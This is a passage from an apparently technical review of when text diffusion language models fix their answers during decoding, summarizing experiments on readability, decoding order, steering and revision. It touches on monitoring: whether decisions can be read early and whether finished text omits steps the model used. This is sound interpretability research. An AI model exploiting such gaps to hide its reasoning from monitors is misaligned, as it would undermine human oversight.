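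The calculation tends to place the decision too early for real text, for two reasons. A real answer can be worded in many ways, so a visible word usually shifts the odds without settling the answer. The formula also assumes that tokens appear in random order. In the museum example, "No, it is closed today" and "Yes, it is open today" differ in two of six positions, so two tokens revealed at random would leave the answer unknown 40% of the time. A decoder that reveals high-confidence tokens first would tend to start with the comma and "is", which fit both answers, and this would delay the decision.

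Li, Karan and Chen tested real text using autoregressive models. They cut off growing portions of a finished answer and had the model rewrite the missing part 100 times. In 42% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to competition mathematics problems, the chance of reaching the original result jumped by more than 50 percentage points between one cut and the next. The share was 30% for Phi-3 and 17% for Qwen-2.5. Sharp windows therefore occur in ordinary language, but most answers to these problems had no jump this large.

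### Correct answers halfway through decoding

The best-known evidence from text diffusion comes from attempts to make it faster. In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran LLaDA-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. At every step they recorded the model's top guess for each position, whether or not the decoder kept it, and noted when the guesses for the answer were first correct. They counted only runs that ended with the correct answer.

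| Decoding procedure | Correct by 25% of the steps | Correct by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the most confident guesses, in blocks of 32 tokens | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with "Answer:" placed near the end of the canvas | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Keeps random guesses, in a single block of 256 tokens | 88.5% | 97.2% |

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, up to 99% of the answers were correct by halfway through generation. These results show how early the answer can be read from the model's guesses. Nobody tried to change the answer after it appeared there.

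Adding "Answer:" fixes where the answer will go but adds no mathematical information, yet the figure rises from 24% to 76%. This suggests that many answers in the first row may have been missing from the halfway guesses partly because the format was not yet fixed. For the same reason, a reader who looks for a decision at a particular position can conclude that it was made later than it was.

The 97% figure needs more caution because it counts a guess from the first time it is correct, even if the guess changes again later. It also leaves out the runs that went wrong, which favors the random procedure because that procedure is less accurate. In a separate comparison, the random procedure solved 63.8% of problems and the confident procedure solved 71.3%. The two procedures also used different block sizes, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the choice of guesses.

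A monitor would also not have the correct answer in advance, so it would have to rely on the model's confidence. Li, Zhou and colleagues built a decoder, Prophet, that does this. Prophet measures the gap between the scores of the two leading candidates, averaged over the answer's positions. Once the gap passes a threshold, which becomes less strict as the run goes on, Prophet fills all the remaining blanks at once. On GSM8K it stopped after about 160 of 256 steps on average and solved 77.9% of the problems, compared with 77.1% for full decoding. A usable signal was therefore available about 62% of the way through the run. With Prophet, Dream needed less than a third of the steps on Sudoku puzzles, but LLaDA still needed 83% of them on programming.

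In runs that ended with a wrong answer, by contrast, the answer usually changed for the last time in the final fifth of the steps. This helps Prophet, which rarely stops early on a mistake, but it makes early warning of a mistake harder.

### Accepting each token when it is ready

Kohut, Shykula and colleagues (2026), in *Just on Time*, applied the same idea to individual tokens. Their decoder accepts the top guess for a blank as soon as it is 90 times as probable as the runner-up, or less if neighbouring tokens are already visible. They compared it with full decoding on 500 GSM8K problems, using Dream:

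| | Full decoding | Threshold of 90 | Threshold of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 83.2% | 81.0% | 71.4% |
| Same final answer as full decoding | – | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Reduction in steps | – | 5.7-fold | 7.7-fold |

On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the reduction was nearly twentyfold, and the model solved 58.5% of the tasks instead of 59.1%. Most tokens in these outputs must have been predictable long before a standard decoder would have accepted them.

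In theory, a confident guess should also rarely be overturned. Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate. When the decoder accepts a guess at a ratio of 90 to 1, the runner-up has at most a 1/91 share of the probability that the two hold between them. As the rest of the text appears, that share can rise or fall, but on average it stays the same, like the stake of a gambler in a fair game. For the runner-up to overtake, the share has to reach 1/2, and the chance of that is at most

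(1/91) ÷ (1/2) = 2/91 ≈ 2.2%

For a model with accurate probabilities, this connects readability to one kind of openness. Once a token is predictable at odds of 90 to 1, randomness in the rest of the run will seldom change it, though a deliberate intervention still might. Over 256 tokens, the bound allows up to 5.6 reversals per answer on average, but most tokens exceed the threshold by a wide margin and would contribute less.

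The change in 12.6% of final answers is therefore unsurprising. Some of these changes may be unrelated to early acceptance, because full decoding of Dream involved a little randomness, so two full runs might also disagree. Kohut and colleagues don't report how often full runs disagree.

In one of their examples of failure, the problem describes a recipe that makes 32 ounces of sauce from half as many ounces of tomatoes. The fast decoder accepted "× 2" where full decoding wrote "/2". The rest of the solution was consistent with that step and reached 64 ounces instead of 16. When a single early token settles a choice, the choice can be nearly impossible to see beforehand and still affect the whole text.

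Kohut and colleagues also reran Prophet and got much worse results than originally reported. On GSM8K, Dream's score fell from 81.1% to 68.6%, and LLaDA's from 74.5% to 64.4%. Their thresholds were slightly laxer than those in the original GSM8K experiments, which may explain part of the loss. Even so, a decoder that treats the whole answer as settled at one moment seems fragile, while one that lets each token settle separately keeps most of the accuracy. This fits the idea that text, like an image, has many decision times instead of one.

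The two papers agree that harder problems take longer to settle. When Kohut and colleagues sorted the 500 problems by how quickly the decoder finished, the error rate was 30% in the slowest fifth and 7% in the fastest. The outputs that are easiest to read early are therefore also the ones most likely to be correct.

### Activity at positions that are still blank

Top guesses show only the end result of the network's computation. To look inside the network, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on LLaDA and Dream in *DLM-Scope*. They ran Dream on 800 GSM8K questions, revealing one token at each of 128 steps, and compared the most active features at each blank position with those at the same position one step earlier.

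When the decoder started with the positions it was most confident about, the features at blank positions changed most in the early steps and then settled quickly, before those positions were filled. This resembles the image results, in which internal activity took on the shape of the final picture before anything was visible.

Stable features don't guarantee a good decision, or any decision, so the resemblance between text and image diffusion is weaker than it looks. When the decoder filled positions in random order, the features changed little throughout, yet the model solved only 8% of the problems, compared with 56% and 59% for two confidence-based orders. A confidence-based decoder also fills the easy positions first, so the average over blank positions at later steps covers a smaller, harder set.

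After a token became visible, the features at its position kept changing in the deeper layers, especially under the confidence-based orders. The network can therefore commit to a token while its representation of that token is still adapting to the words that appear around it, so a probe at that position could give different readings before and after those words appear.

### When topic, sentiment and style take shape

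For images, Tinaz and colleagues could compare when a property was readable with when they could still change it. The closest equivalent for text is *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026), which studied LLaDA, Dream and two much smaller models, MDLM and SEDD, with 124 million parameters each. Zhou and colleagues looked for autoencoder features that distinguish sports from business news, positive from negative film reviews, and formal from informal writing. They then generated new texts and tracked how the average activity of these features grew.

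In MDLM, the topic features reached half of their total growth after 22 of 1,024 steps (2% of the run), and the sentiment features after 232 steps (23%). The masked calculation suggests a reason. If the share of visible tokens matches the share of steps completed, a choice has a 50% chance of being known at 2% of the run when the alternatives differ at about 32 positions, and at 23% when they differ at about three. These numbers are only illustrative, because feature growth isn't the same as the chance of knowing the choice. Still, it is plausible that an article's topic affects words throughout the text while its sentiment depends on a handful.

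The other models fit the pattern less neatly. The table shows how much of the growth in the deepest layer studied occurred in the first eighth of the run.

| Model | Topic | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 71% | not stated |
| SEDD | 75% | not stated |
| LLaDA | roughly 30% | about 72% |
| Dream | 0% | 0% |

In LLaDA, sentiment emerged before topic, the reverse of the order in MDLM. In Dream, all three properties emerged only in the last quarter. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Dream inherited this from the autoregressive model whose weights it started with. Text diffusion models form different properties at different times, as image models do, but the order varies between models.

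Feature growth is at most evidence about an attribute's readability, although Zhou and colleagues say that attributes "commit". They averaged feature growth over many texts and discarded those that a classifier couldn't label confidently, so it doesn't show how well an observer could predict the outcome of a single run.

### Steering while a property forms

Their second experiment does bear on openness. They pushed the features towards a chosen topic, sentiment or style, either by the same amount at every step or in proportion to how fast the property was forming. The table gives averages for steering one property at a time. Control is a classifier's confidence that the text has the intended property. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to another language model, and lower values usually mean more natural writing.

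| Model | Control without steering | Control, equal steering | Control, timed steering | Perplexity, equal steering | Perplexity, timed steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34% | 90% | 89% | 86 | 60 |
| SEDD | 33% | 98% | 89% | 84 | 49 |
| Dream | 31% | 99.5% | 99% | 36 | 21 |

For LLaDA, where perplexity was unreliable, timed steering raised a fluency rating from 2.6 to 3.0 out of 5 but lowered control from 95% to 85%. Across all models, timed steering gave better text than the other method in 82% of comparisons at equal control. The effect of an intervention depends on its timing in text diffusion models, as it does in Tinaz and colleagues' style edits.

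Dream provides the clearest evidence that topic, sentiment and style can still be changed late in a run. Its features grew only in the last quarter of the steps, so timed steering intervened only then, and it still achieved almost full control. However, fluency fell from 3.8 to 2.2 out of 5, so some of that control may have come from forcing words into sentences where they didn't fit.

Evidence that a property closes is harder to find. *DLM-Scope* steered its features at every step, so its results can't show when a property closes. Zhou and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include runs steered only after a property had formed. In MDLM, for instance, they could have left the first eighth of the run unsteered and tried to change the topic during the rest. If even strong steering failed then, the result would parallel Tinaz and colleagues' finding in images, where they could no longer move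 a dog by the middle of the run.

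## The case that the decoding rule decides when text is fixed

Image diffusion models form coarse structure first because noise hides fine detail before broad patterns. Masking doesn't impose a similar order on text, because at any given noise level, training hides every token with the same probability, whether it is a comma or part of an argument's conclusion. During generation, the model reveals one token or a small batch at a time, and an engineer chooses the rule that selects them. On this view, that rule mostly determines when the model fixes its answer.

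In the museum example, the decoder accepted its most confident guesses first, so "No" appeared last. A left-to-right decoder would have accepted "No" and the comma at step 1, committing to the answer two steps earlier from the same predictions.

### Answers that come before their reasoning

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, measured this effect by recording the step at which each token committed. They call a response *answer-first* if its final answer commits before the median token of the reasoning that precedes it on the page. Readers can't tell this from the finished text, because the reasoning still appears first.

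The experiment compared unrestricted decoding, which can accept a token anywhere on the canvas, with *frontier gating*. Under gating, the decoder can accept tokens only at positions before f + 16, where f is the position of the leftmost blank, so it fills the canvas roughly from left to right. The network, the prompt, the method of scoring tokens and the number accepted per step are the same in both conditions.

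The experiment ran LLaDA-8B with a canvas of 512 positions on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Under unrestricted decoding, the answer committed 23% of the way through the run, the median reasoning token committed at 50%, and 73.9% of responses were answer-first. With gating, the answer committed at 96%, no response was answer-first, and accuracy rose from 27.5% to 35.6%.

The effect depended on canvas length and the model. Each cell below gives the median share of a response's reasoning that committed after the answer under unrestricted decoding, followed by the accuracy gain from gating in percentage points. LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA with further training on human preferences.

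| Canvas positions | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80%, +9.3 | 84%, +13.0 | 2%, +3.2 |
| 512 | 77%, +8.1 | 80%, +6.9 | 2%, +2.4 |
| 1,024 | 2%, +0.4 | 6%, +4.9 | 1%, +5.3 |

On a short canvas, the two LLaDA models usually fixed an answer early and then filled the remaining space with reasoning that could no longer change it. On the longest canvas, a typical response committed almost no reasoning after the answer, and gating helped less, but about 43% of LLaDA-8B's responses still committed at least a tenth of their reasoning after the answer. Engineers choose the canvas length, and changing it changed the order of commitment without any change to the model. Dream mostly committed its answers after the reasoning at every length, yet gating still helped it somewhat, so answering too early can't fully explain the gains.

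Yeom and colleagues varied the width of the gate from 1 to 128 positions. This changed when the answer was fixed but made no clear difference to accuracy, so more delay wasn't always better. Every width did better than unrestricted decoding.

On the school math problems of GSM8K, asking LLaDA-8B to think step by step raised the share of answer-first responses from 15.9% to 24.5% and lowered accuracy under unrestricted decoding from 76.9% to 74.3%. With gating, accuracy was 82.5% without the instruction and 83.2% with it. Without the instruction, gating corrected 59.5% of the wrong answers in answer-first responses, but only 16.4% of the other wrong answers. This comparison is observational, and the two groups of questions may differ in other ways. For example, answer-first responses were much more common on problems that needed more steps.

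Gating made no difference when the model had nothing to reorder. When Yeom and colleagues asked the model for the answer alone, the response was about seven tokens long and fitted inside the gate, and all 250 outputs were identical under both rules. Gating also had no measurable benefit on two sets of programming tasks, where the whole function is the answer.

### Delaying only the answer

Gating changes the order of the whole text, so it can't show that the timing of the answer itself matters. Yeom and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on 640 GSM8K problems, which they turned into multiple-choice questions with four options:

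1. They set up a canvas with 280 blanks for reasoning, the words "Final answer:" and one blank for the letter A, B, C or D.
2. They let the model fill the canvas normally and noted when each position committed.
3. They ran it again but kept the answer blank until step 140, halfway through.
4. In a separate run, they instead kept one reasoning position blank until step 140. They chose a position that had originally committed at almost the same step as the answer.

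The last run is the matched control. If holding back any early token were enough to improve the result, both delays should help equally.

| Model | Accuracy with no delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Options changed by delaying the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 7.2% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 8.0% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | 24.7% |

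Delaying the answer scored 2.5, 2.2 and 13.9 points higher than delaying the reasoning token. The reasoning delay overrode the decoder's choices more often, so the advantage didn't come simply from disrupting the decoder more. This means that for some questions the normal rule had fixed an answer that the model would later have changed, usually for the better.

The result is harder to apply to free text. With a reserved slot, LLaDA-8B normally committed its answer 2% of the way through the run and Dream at 0.7%, compared with 23% and 42% when they answered MATH-500 freely. The test shows the harm of committing an answer almost immediately, which these models don't usually do when they write freely. Dream's large gain also started from a low accuracy that Yeom and colleagues couldn't explain, so it doesn't show that Dream is especially prone to answering too soon.

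The control matched the timing of the two tokens but not their influence. An answer letter may affect the surrounding text far more than a typical word of reasoning does. Delaying an important intermediate result, such as a subtotal, would show whether the answer position is special or whether any influential token would have the same effect.

### Why studies disagree about LLaDA and Dream

Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, found that LLaDA writes nearly from left to right while Dream does not. They studied the base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and had each decode a canvas of 1,024 positions. Asked about a mountain range, LLaDA had written an unbroken opening by step 16. Dream had also written an opening, but had placed the word "Park" further on, with blanks in between. By step 64, Dream had added "canyons" and "Tetons" in other gaps.

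Guo and Tan attribute the difference largely to the decoding strategies. LLaDA accepts a fixed number of its most probable tokens, which usually come straight after the existing text. Dream accepts the positions with the lowest entropy, wherever they are. This is plausible, but Guo and Tan didn't swap the rules between the models, which also differ in their training.

Hou and Kwok (2026), in *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models*, got the opposite ranking. When the instruction-tuned versions did programming tasks and accepted the most probable token, Dream was generally closer to left-to-right order than LLaDA. Under strict left-to-right order, Dream solved 52.4% of the tasks, slightly more than under any other rule they tried. LLaDA solved 41.5%, compared with 45.7% under its best rule.

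Decoding settings can even reverse the order in which a model fills in text. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced the instruction-tuned Dream model on one GSM8K problem. At its default temperature of 0.1, Dream wrote roughly from left to right. At a temperature of zero, and without the default filter that removes unlikely words, it wrote from right to left. It placed end-of-text markers first, which left room for a truncated answer of only three tokens. These settings change the probabilities before the decoder ranks positions by entropy, so they affect which positions are filled first as well as which words the model chooses.

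This is only one trace, but both runs used the same weights and problem, so the reversal must have come from the settings. The claim that Dream doesn't write left to right therefore applies only to a particular decoder and task.

Restricting the order in which a decoder fixes positions can greatly improve accuracy. He et al. tested a fast decoder that accepts every guess made with at least 90% confidence. When it worked through the canvas in blocks of 32 positions, LLaDA solved 76.4% of GSM8K problems and Dream solved 81.7%. Without blocks, they solved 54.6% and 35.6%. The decoder often accepted confident guesses near the end of the canvas before filling in the working that should have supported them. In Dream, these guesses were often end markers that cut the response short.

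Training also affects the order, because it determines which guesses the model is confident about. Hou and Kwok calculated how often masked training shows a model the situation it would face in left-to-right writing, with the first k of L tokens visible and all the others blank. If training hides each token with probability t, and draws t evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of this pattern is

∫₀¹ (1−t)^k · t^(L−k) dt = 1 / ((L+1) · C(L, k))

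where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of L. In the middle of a 1,024-token text, the chance is about 10⁻³¹⁰. Block diffusion models train on one short block at a time, with all earlier text visible. For the first position in a block of 32, the chance is 1/33, or about 3%. SDAR, a block model that Hou and Kwok tested, did keep closer to left-to-right order than LLaDA or Dream. It also started from an autoregressive model, as Dream did, so its order probably reflects both stages of training.

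### The order in DiffusionGemma

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded which positions DiffusionGemma's sampler accepted at each step in 600 generations. They measured order with Kendall's τ_b, which compares every pair of tokens. τ_b is 1 if acceptance runs strictly from left to right, 0 if there is no tendency either way, and −1 if it runs strictly from right to left. Without ties, a value of 0.5 would mean three quarters of the pairs were in left-to-right order.

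| Task | τ_b | Tokens accepted per step | Pairs accepted in the same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% |
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Open-ended requests | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% |
| Structured data (JSON) | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% |

On most tasks, DiffusionGemma tends to fix text from left to right, but only loosely. A process that filled successive blocks of 16 tokens would score 0.94–0.96 on the mathematics, open-ended and code tasks. With JSON, whose brackets and field names are predictable in advance, the order is close to random. All six tasks used the same sampler, so the decoding rule alone doesn't determine the order, and these differences must come from the text and the model's predictions.

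Including padding can distort τ_b. The sampler accepts the padding after the end of each text first, and when Asaria and colleagues included it, τ_b came out near −0.9. They also recorded only the first time the sampler accepted each position, although it later dropped at least one accepted token in 380 of the 600 runs. Recalculating τ_b on the other 220 runs gave similar values.

The sampler favours tokens with low entropy, but low entropy indicated correctness only in some tasks. In mathematics, a randomly chosen correct response had lower average entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% of the time. For factual questions the figure was 47%, no better than chance. A rule based on entropy may therefore delay fixing a mathematical answer until the working is in place, but fix false factual claims as readily as true ones.

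### Letting the predictions set the block size

In decoders that work in blocks, everything in a block becomes permanent when the block ends. A fixed block length can therefore cut a number or an equation in half and commit the first part before the model has settled the rest. *When to Commit?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) proposes variable-size blocks that end where later text would make little difference to their contents.

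Their decoder first drafts a stretch of text. For each possible end point, it predicts the tokens up to that point twice, once without the rest of the draft and once with it. Let S be the average difference between the two sets of predictions, and n the number of tokens in the candidate block. The decoder chooses the end point with the highest value of

ln(n) − n · S

A block of 20 tokens with S = 0.01 scores 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. A block of 40 tokens with S = 0.05 scores 3.7 − 2.0 = 1.7, so the decoder commits the shorter block and reconsiders the rest. Replacing fixed blocks of 64 tokens with this rule, without retraining the model, raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.4 points on mathematics and programming tasks.

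Under this rule, the decoder commits text when the model's predictions appear to have settled. This sign is imperfect because the "later text" is only the model's own draft. If the draft contains a mistake that fits an earlier mistake, the two sets of predictions will agree and the decoder will commit both mistakes.

### Does the rule move the decision or only its record?

Defenders of the view that text follows the same pattern as images can reply that a decoding rule only selects among predictions the model has already formed. In the museum example, "No" was the top guess at step 1 whichever rule the decoder used. Accepting it at step 1 or step 3 changes when the decision is recorded on the canvas, but perhaps not when the model settled on "no".

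Some of the evidence supports this. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that correct answers were often the top guess well before decoding ended. In a controlled test by Yeom and colleagues, LLaDA-8B gave the same answer to about 93% of the questions even when the decoder held the answer back until halfway through decoding. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that masked diffusion models stay accurate when a prompt asks them to print the answer before the reasoning, whereas autoregressive models get much worse. It attributes this to the model being unsure of the answer at first, so that a confidence-based rule leaves the answer blank until the reasoning has settled. On that account, text is fixed in the order in which the model's predictions settle.

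But an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model had decided early. These problems have a correct answer, and a model that was still undecided could reach it by either route.

Hou and Kwok also give direct evidence that the rule can change the outcome. In their example, SDAR had written the first line of a Python function. Its top guess for the next position was "if", with 20% confidence, and its top guess for the position after that was "=", with 28%. Under a rule that accepts the most confident guess, SDAR filled in "=", which forced the earlier position to become a variable name. The finished program had no check for empty input and failed a test. Under a left-to-right rule, SDAR filled in "if", and the finished program included the check and passed. Both runs started from the same canvas and the same predictions, so the program was not yet fixed at that point, and the choice of rule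 determined which one SDAR wrote.

He et al. show why the order can matter for answers too. They took 2,000 worked arithmetic solutions, hid the final answer and some digits of the working, and had the model predict the answer in a single pass. They then compared different sets of hidden digits within the same problem. Among problems that LLaDA sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, with eight digits hidden, it got 14.6% of the answers wrong when it was fairly sure of the missing digits and 38.8% when it was unsure. For these problems, the predicted answer depends on which parts of the working are visible, and the decoding rule controls that.

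The reply therefore seems right where the model strongly favours one outcome, but not where several are close. Neither side has established how common each case is, because commitment times record only visible tokens. Separating the two explanations requires a second way to date the decision, such as prompt switching:

1. Run LLaDA on the same questions with unrestricted decoding and with frontier gating.
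2. At a chosen step, change a number in the question so that a different answer becomes correct, then let the run finish.
3. Under each rule, find the latest step at which the final answer still follows the new question at least half the time.

Under unrestricted decoding, the switch can't work once the answer has been committed, which typically happens 23% of the way through on MATH-500. The gated runs are more informative because their answers stay blank until about 96% of the way through. If the switch also stopped working at around 23% in those runs, gating would have delayed only when the answer was written, not when it was decided. If the switch kept working much later, this would mean that early commitment had fixed the answer in the unrestricted runs.

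The visible working complicates this test, because by the middle of a gated run it contains results based on the old number and may fix the answer by itself. An experimenter could control for that by copying one half-finished canvas with the answer still blank and finishing the copies under each rule, with some randomness in the choice of words. If the two rules produced the same mix of answers, the choice of rule would no longer matter after that point, whereas a different mix would mean it still influenced the decision. The best prompts would have no correct answer, such as a request to choose and describe a city, so that the runs couldn't agree merely because the model had worked out the right answer each time.

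## Whether a text decision can still be revised once it starts to form

Once a model has written most of its reasoning, its decision may already be hard to change even if the answer is still blank, because the model tends to choose an answer that fits that reasoning. Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, tested this by giving masked diffusion models new evidence partway through a run, then blanking out different parts of what the models had already written.

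### Reopening the answer or the whole response

They used 150 multiple-choice questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question requires facts from at least two Wikipedia articles. The canvas had a reserved space for evidence, 64 positions for reasoning and one for the answer letter. Each run had 32 steps:

1. The model fills in the reasoning and the answer, starting with its most confident guesses, while the evidence space stays blank.
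2. At step 20, the experimenters write the evidence into its space.
3. At step 24, they leave the canvas alone, blank out the answer, or blank out both the answer and the reasoning.
4. The model completes the canvas. After either kind of reset, it fills in the reasoning before the answer.

The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA, a newer version of LLaDA.

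| Evidence | No reset | Answer reopened | Answer and reasoning reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41.3% | 55.6% | 96.7% |
| None | 41.3% | 42.0% | 33.6% |
| False | 41.3% | 37.1% | 8.7% |

Without a reset, the evidence made no difference because the models had always committed to an answer before it arrived. Resetting the answer helped only a little. Even with the correct evidence on the canvas, the models wrote the same letter again in 72% of runs. Only 41% of the original answers were right, so at least 30% of runs repeated a wrong answer.

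Reopening the reasoning also gives the model a fresh attempt, which could help by itself. To allow for this, Liao and Li ran the same resets with a message that no evidence was available, and subtracted the change in accuracy:

(96.7 − 55.6) − (33.6 − 42.0) = 49.5 percentage points

They report 49.6, calculated before rounding. A fresh attempt without evidence actually lowered accuracy, so it can't explain the gain.

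In the false evidence, one of the wrong options replaced the correct answer in the supporting sentences. The models chose that option 51.1% of the time when only the answer was reset and 90.0% of the time when the reasoning was reset too. Resetting the reasoning therefore makes a model more likely to follow the evidence on the canvas, whether or not it is true.

The 55.6% is more informative than the 96.7%, because it shows how little new evidence changes the outcome when the model's reasoning is already in place. The 96.7% doesn't really measure revision. When the experimenters blank out everything the model wrote, they are in effect starting a new run with the evidence present from the beginning.

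The effect was also much smaller when decoding involved randomness. On a separate set of 50 questions, the same subtraction gave 60 points for Dream and LLaDA when they always chose the most likely token, but 13.8 points when they sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

### Blank answers that evidence doesn't improve

In another experiment, Liao and Li gave Dream and LLaDA arithmetic problems with eight linked calculations and varied when the evidence arrived. When the evidence arrived at step 2, 78% of Dream's answers were still blank, and correct evidence raised accuracy by 36 points compared with no evidence. By step 20, only 16% were blank and the benefit had disappeared. LLaDA had committed 78% of its answers by step 2 and never benefited.

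When correct evidence arrived while the answer was still blank, it raised Dream's accuracy by 33.7 points but lowered LLaDA's by 11.9. The LLaDA figure comes from only 42 cases, but it shows that a model won't necessarily use new evidence well just because its answer is still blank.

Keeping the existing reasoning can also help. When Dream received correct evidence at step 2, it solved 64% of the arithmetic problems if only the answer was reset, but only 38% if the reasoning was reset too, probably because the larger reset discarded useful work.

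### Transplanting the reasoning

To test whether the content of the reasoning matters, Liao and Li moved reasoning between runs on the same HotpotQA question. Both runs received their evidence at step 2. At step 24, Liao and Li replaced one run's reasoning with the other's, blanked out the answer and let the model finish.

| Reasoning on the canvas | Correct answers with correct evidence | Correct answers with false evidence |
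|---|---|---|
| Written with the same evidence | 70.4% | 29.1% |
| Written with the opposite evidence | 54.0% | 48.2% |
| Written with the opposite evidence, then shuffled | 86.2% | 23.8% |
| None | 96.9% | 9.1% |

The transplanted reasoning pulled the answer towards the one it had been written to support. Compared with the shuffled version, the average pull was

½ · [(86.2 − 54.0) + (48.2 − 23.8)] = 28.3 points

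Shuffling keeps the same tokens and fills the same positions, so the pull must come from how the tokens are arranged. Meaning may not be the only cause, because shuffled text is also less fluent and the models may give it less weight.

When given correct evidence, the models did better with shuffled reasoning from the opposite run (86.2%) than with their own intact reasoning (70.4%), even though they had written most of their own reasoning with the correct evidence available. Coherent reasoning can apparently reduce the influence of the evidence even when the two should agree.

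The influence was also spread over many tokens. On 50 questions, Liao and Li ranked the reasoning tokens by how much removing each one changed the probability of the current answer. Accuracy was 46% when they reopened only the answer, 70% when they also reopened the 48 most influential of the 64 reasoning tokens, and 99% when they reopened everything. This ranking, at least, did not identify a few key words that one could erase to reopen the decision.

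### Free-form answers

The results varied more when the models had to write a short answer instead of choosing a letter. This table gives the share of 100 new questions on which the answer exactly matched the correct one, after correct evidence arrived at step 20.

| Model | No reset | Answer reopened | Answer and reasoning reopened | Gain from reopening the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 13% | 65% | 66% | +1 point |
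| LLaDA | 0% | 8% | 54% | +46 points |
| iLLaDA | 1% | 4% | 67% | +63 points |

Without evidence, every model scored zero after either reset, so subtracting those scores doesn't change the gains. Reopening only the answer was enough for Dream here, but on the multiple-choice questions it had gained 41 points from reopening the reasoning too. So whether a decision lies in the answer or the reasoning depends on the task as well as the model.

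Liao and Li don't explain the difference. It may be because the evidence space in this experiment initially contained a statement that no passage was available. LLaDA and iLLaDA may have written reasoning that treated the question as unanswerable, then written answers that matched that reasoning.

### Revision in DiffusionGemma

Unlike these masked models, DiffusionGemma can revise its answer as it fills in its reasoning, without a reset. In the square-numbers example from the first section, Engels and colleagues saw the model correct its answer from 9 to 8 as it worked out the square roots of 400 and 800. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* shows a similar change from "Yes" to "No" on a puzzle about a frog.

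But DiffusionGemma sometimes keeps a wrong answer even after its reasoning points to a different one. Engels and colleagues call this lock-in, and found it common when the correct answer has a different number of tokens from the wrong one, because all the later text would have to move. In the square-numbers run, while the model was still split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer (most likely 12), the two-digit version placed all the following text one position later. The model dropped that version before it corrected the answer, so the correction didn't move any text. Engels and colleagues suggest that self-correction may depend on the answer staying uncertain until the reasoning has settled.

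Engels and colleagues call this mixture of two versions "sequence smearing". The model can also smear a single word over several positions when it predicts the word before it predicts exactly where the word goes. For example, "bracket" appeared across much of the description of a function that checks brackets. The two versions of the square-numbers response differed only in the answer and the spacing, and Engels and colleagues found no convincing case of two candidates with quite different meanings. So there is no good evidence yet that DiffusionGemma can hold, say, a refusal and a harmful answer as complete alternatives at the same time.

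The length of a response is readable especially early. When Engels and colleagues asked for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, the model was nearly certain after one step that every position beyond 55 would be padding. The finished response had 50 tokens. If p_i is the predicted probability that position i is padding, the expected length is

E[L] = Σ (1 − p_i)

For instance, if the first 40 positions certainly contain text, each of the next 20 has a 50% chance of being padding, and the rest are certainly padding, the expected length is 40 + 10 = 50. When the team varied the number of sentences requested, this estimate tracked the final length closely after one step and almost perfectly by the third. They didn't test whether the length could still change. If it is also hard to change, it could contribute to lock-in by leaving no room for a longer answer.

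The finished text may also leave out a step that the model used. Engels and colleagues asked for a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term depends on earlier ones, but with "Gold" in place of any final digit 3, so that 13 becomes "1Gold". In some runs, DiffusionGemma first predicted the 3, filled in the later terms, and only then replaced the digit with "Gold". In others, the 3 stayed. The team inferred from the order of the predictions that the model needed the digit to calculate the next terms, but they didn't test this by removing the digit. Even so, they found DiffusionGemma about as monitorable overall as its autoregressive counterpart.

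### How often answers change

These are selected examples, and Engels and colleagues leave open how often each behaviour occurs. In *RES*, Pynadath, Perez-Nieves and colleagues (2026) found that, at DiffusionGemma's default setting, about 97–99% of positions never changed after the sampler first accepted them. On a 256-token canvas, the remaining 1–3% would be about three to eight tokens, which is consistent with Asaria and colleagues' finding that most runs dropped at least one accepted token.

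Those few changes have a small effect on accuracy. In *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026) froze every token as soon as DiffusionGemma accepted it, and accuracy over four tasks fell by 2.7 points from 94.3%. Revision matters much more when the sampler accepts less certain guesses to save time. At the loosest setting that Pynadath and colleagues tried, accuracy was about 20% when tokens were frozen and 70% when they could still be revised.

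These figures don't count predictions that changed before the sampler accepted them. The 9 in the square-numbers example had only moderate confidence, so the sampler may never have accepted it. Answers could therefore change more often than accepted tokens do.

Being able to overwrite tokens doesn't mean a model will make useful revisions. Sumi is a text diffusion model that, like DiffusionGemma, starts from random tokens. *Sumi* (2026) tested the model with up to seven extra passes over finished text. The model often overwrote tokens but usually changed them back, and at most one answer in 30 ended up different.

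*LOCKR* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) measured lock-in on about 100,000 problems from each of several mathematics datasets, with prompts that asked for the answer before the reasoning. It counted an answer as locked in if the answer stayed the same throughout the second quarter of the run.

| Model and dataset | Correct answer locked in | Wrong answer locked in | No answer locked in | Correct at the end |
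|---|---|---|---|---|
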